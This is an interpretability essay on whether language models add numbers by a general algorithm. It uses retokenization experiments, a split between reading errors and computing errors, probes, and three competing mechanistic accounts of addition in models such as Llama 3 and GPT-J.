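A model whose accuracy stays the same however numbers are split into tokens may still lack a general algorithm for addition. The shortcut adder's accuracy doesn't depend on the split at all, yet it gets a quarter of seven-digit sums wrong. Its insensitivity is evidence about how it reads numbers rather than how it adds them. A model could also rebuild its canonical tokens in the early layers and then apply rules tied to those tokens, in which case its algorithm would not be abstract.

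A model can also behave differently under two splits even when its average accuracy is the same. If it solves 90 of 100 problems under each split, it may fail the same ten both times or a completely different ten. If failures under the two splits were independent, it would fail only about one problem under both.

Jain and colleagues found that this kind of variation is common in other tasks. They gave OLMo 2 7B Instruct the same programming and maths problems under several random splits, always taking the most probable next token. As they added splits, the share of problems the model solved under at least one split rose, and it solved some programming tasks only with an unusual split. They didn't test plain addition, but if two splits give the same average accuracy there, the results still need to be compared problem by problem, as with separator tests.

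Getting the same wrong answer under several splits is especially informative. If a model answers 301 to 246 + 155 under each of them, the splits probably feed into the same computation, because independent mistakes would rarely produce the same number. That computation may still not be a general algorithm, as is the case for the shortcut adder.

### Separating reading from computing

The toy adders suggest splitting accuracy into two factors. If we ignore lucky answers after a misreading,

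P(correct) = P(read) × P(correct | read).

P(read) is the probability that the model reads both addends correctly, and P(correct | read) is its accuracy on the problems where it does.

| | Canonical split | New split |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both addends correctly | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Correct overall | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Correct when it reads both correctly | 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.80 = 0.975 |

Overall accuracy fell by 20 points, but accuracy on problems where the model read the numbers correctly barely changed. This would suggest that the new split interferes with reading the numbers and that the model adds about as well as before.

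P(read) is the probability that the model reads both addends correctly. If misreadings of the two are independent and equally likely, a P(read) of 0.80 means a probability of about 0.89 for each number. A researcher who tests single numbers therefore has to square the measured accuracy to get P(read).

Testing reading on the same problems used for addition also helps. If the model reads 800 of 1,000 problems correctly and answers 780 of those 800 correctly, the margin of error for its accuracy on them is about one percentage point. If the reading rate comes from a separate set of 1,000 problems, the margin is more than four points, which is enough to hide a modest change in how well the model adds.

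Problems that the model reads correctly may be easier than average. If it misreads mainly long numbers, the remaining problems will have shorter numbers, and P(correct | read) will be too high. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the model's accuracy under both splits on the problems it reads correctly under the new split.

### Where the decomposition fails

The formula can identify the source of errors only if P(read) is measured accurately. Suppose the column adder could also copy tokens. Given 830, 208, 0, it would pass the copy test by repeating all three, but then add 830208000 instead of 8302080. P(read) would be set to 1 and accuracy would be zero, so the formula would attribute the errors to the adding, even though the program adds correctly. Asking how many digits the number has would reveal the misreading, because the program would output nine instead of seven.

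A copy test can also be too hard. A model may read a number well enough to add it but make mistakes when writing it out in an odd format. Suppose addition succeeds 78% of the time and copying 80%, while the reading used in addition succeeds 95% of the time. The true accuracy given correct reading is 0.78 / 0.95, or about 0.82, but dividing by the copy score gives about 0.98, which hides the fact that addition has become much worse. If copying succeeds only 70% of the time, dividing gives about 1.11. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the copy test must not be measuring the reading that addition needs.

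Probes offer a more direct check, because the model must read a column's digits to compute its sum. When Wen and colleagues had Qwen3 4B add three ten-digit numbers, it wrote about 86% of the answer digits correctly. They then rebuilt the digits from the column sum and the carry, taking one from a probe and the other from the true calculation.

| Column sum | Carry | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
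| From the probe | From the probe | 86.7% |
| From the probe | True value | 96.0% |
| True value | From the probe | 90.5% |

Supplying the true carry helped more than supplying the true column sum, so most of the errors seem to come from the carry rather than from reading the digits. Qwen3 gives each digit its own token, so it has no alternative splits to compare, but the same analysis would work on a model that has them.

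A deeper problem is that the model may use a different computation when numbers are split in a new way. The value 0.975 could come from the usual procedure or from another that is about as accurate, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

There is some evidence that models switch procedures. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a formula for how accuracy should fall with length if one procedure runs throughout and small errors in attention build up. It has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For *q* = 2, it reduces to

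accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the number of digits. If *r* were 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at 50 digits and 63% at 100.

The formula fit the addition results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different algorithms for different lengths, so they wrote a prompt telling the models to break the numbers into lists of digits and follow fixed steps, without mentioning addition. With this prompt, the formula fit the results of all three models.

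This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, since the prompt changed more than the choice of algorithm. The models also reasoned before answering, so any switch may have happened in their written reasoning rather than within a forward pass. Still, if length can change the procedure, a new split might change it too, so a researcher can't assume that P(correct | read) describes the same computation in both columns of the table.

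### Three accounts of how models add

These inferences are harder to judge because researchers disagree about how models add ordinary numbers. They have proposed at least three accounts, and much of the evidence comes from the same few models.

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, and argue that these models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. They first used activation patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only those parts and replacing all other activity with its average preserved 96% of performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

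They then compared each neuron with a list of simple rules, such as "the result lies in a certain range" or "the first operand is even". A neuron counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for a rule lowered accuracy on the problems the rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less.

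Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But together, those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less strongly. This is some evidence for the account, though it covers only rules that people found easy to recognize. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that studying models with single-digit tokens might lead to a different conclusion.

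*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes something closer to an algorithm, based on how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. In its account, a model represents each number as a kind of helix, which combines positions on dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps with a value that grows with the number. The model adds by turning the dials. For example, starting at 6 on the ten-step dial and moving 7 steps leads to 3, the last digit of 13.

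To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" replaced the hidden state of an addend with a version built only from the fitted helix. The replacement had 86% of the real state's effect on the correct answer's score. The paper also found that attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly brings the addends to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

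They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and acknowledge that the dials may be one of several methods. The evidence was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

The third account is digit-wise addition, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. The main evidence is the experiment in which Baeumel and colleagues copied one group's activity from one sum to another, which often changed only the matching digit of the answer. They also looked at the 20 most digit-sensitive neurons per group and layer in Llama 3 8B and found patterns that resemble heuristics. One neuron in the hundreds group was active for results from 900 to 999. Nikankin and colleagues would class this as a rule about the size of the result, but it could equally be a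 response to a hundreds digit of 9. A neuron in the units group responded to even results.

That second neuron would fit all three accounts, as a parity rule, a reading of the two-step dial, or part of the units group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit-wise processing, though they describe their survey as small and qualitative. The accounts may therefore be partly compatible. The main disagreement is over how the pieces combine and whether the combination works for sums it hasn't been tuned to.

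### What the accounts predict under a new split

The main evidence for all three accounts comes from numbers that fit into one token, so none of the accounts makes a firm prediction about longer numbers. The table shows the most natural extension of each.

| Account | New split with aligned tokens | New split with misaligned tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Success depends on how well the rules cover the new pairs of tokens | Rules respond to pairs that don't belong together |
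| Trigonometric addition | The dials work for any pair, including pairs that add up to more than 999 | The dials turn by the wrong amounts unless another step regroups the digits |
| Digit-wise addition | Each group of neurons adds its own digits, so errors can affect one digit alone | Digits with different place values meet in the same group, if groups follow position in the token |

Every account predicts that alignment helps, so the gain from right-to-left grouping in Llama 3.1 can't be used to tell which is right, however large it is. Many individual errors can't be used for this either. If the model writes 325 instead of 315, it could be because a size rule was too coarse, a dial was inaccurate, or the tens group failed.

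Pairs of tokens that add up to more than 999 may be more useful. When 208 and 945 are aligned in a longer sum, the model should write 153 and carry 1. Representations that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps are the same for 1153 as for 153, so dropping the thousand should affect them little. A learned rule that detects results between 150 and 180 might not respond to 1153 at all. A researcher could regroup the digits so that some aligned pairs add up to more than 999, and check whether the last two digits of the resulting tokens are less accurate than elsewhere. Lower accuracy would be evidence for rules about size, but equal accuracy would be less informative, because the model may have learned separate rules for such pairs.

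Misaligned tokens are harder for the trigonometric account to explain. Moving a token boundary by one digit means dividing by ten and passing the remainder to the next token, which rotation alone doesn't do. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained addition in GPT-J better than a general-purpose summary of the hidden state did, but explained whole-number division by 5 less well. If regrouping digits relies on a similar kind of division, the model probably needs another mechanism for it.

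### When several algorithms fit

More than one algorithm may still fit the results of better experiments. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to list and test the possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. At least two different algorithms produce identical outputs for XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, while another checks for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

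Méloux and colleagues looked inside the network to settle such questions, using a standard called causal alignment. The researcher matches each intermediate value of a proposed algorithm to some activity in the network, then changes both in the same way. The alignment is perfect if the algorithm and the network always give the same output. In the XOR network, two candidate algorithms each aligned perfectly in several different places.

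XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily pass a test by coincidence. Addition of long numbers has vastly more, so fewer wrong explanations should survive a thorough test. But results on large models also fall far short of perfect alignment. Baeumel and colleagues' swaps in Llama 3 8B changed the tens digit as intended only a third of the time. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction, the theory behind this standard, treats alignment as all or nothing, which makes partial explanations like this one difficult to assess. The paper regards passing the test as necessary for a valid explanation and calls for further criteria.

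Internal evidence can fit several algorithms, and accuracy and errors will fit more. Retokenization can still rule out some of them, because algorithms that give the same answers on canonically tokenized inputs may give different answers on others. For example, the column adder matches a perfect adder on canonically tokenized nine-digit numbers, but not when 412305118 is split into 41, 230, 511, 8. This test works only if each candidate algorithm specifies what should happen under the new split.

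### Matching results to claims

The table assumes that the answer's split is under control and that the tests include enough problems to detect a difference.

| Result | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls, but not on problems the model reads correctly | The new split mainly disrupts reading | Whether the model adds in the same way under both splits |
| Accuracy falls, although copying is perfect | The trouble lies in place value or in adding | Which of the two it is, until a test of place value |
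| Accuracy rises with aligned tokens but not with equally unfamiliar misaligned ones | Misalignment caused errors under the canonical split | Whether the model adds aligned tokens by heuristics or a general algorithm |
| First errors move with the token boundaries | Part of the computation depends on tokens | Whether the fault is in reading, regrouping or carrying |
| First errors stay in the same columns | The difficulty lies in the digits, whatever the split | Whether the cause is a limited rule or noise in a general one |
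| Accuracy returns after the model rewrites the problem | The model can solve the rewritten version | Whether the failed attempt used the same computation |
| Accuracy is equal, but different problems fail | The splits are about equally difficult on average | Whether noise or different procedures cause the failures |
| Accuracy is equal, and the same wrong answers recur | The splits probably lead into a shared computation | Whether that computation is general |
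| Accuracy is near perfect under every split, including on long runs of carries | The model's procedure is general over the range tested | What the procedure is, and whether it works on longer numbers |
| Patches work as well between splits as within one | The splits share the part that the patch changed | How the rest of the computation works |
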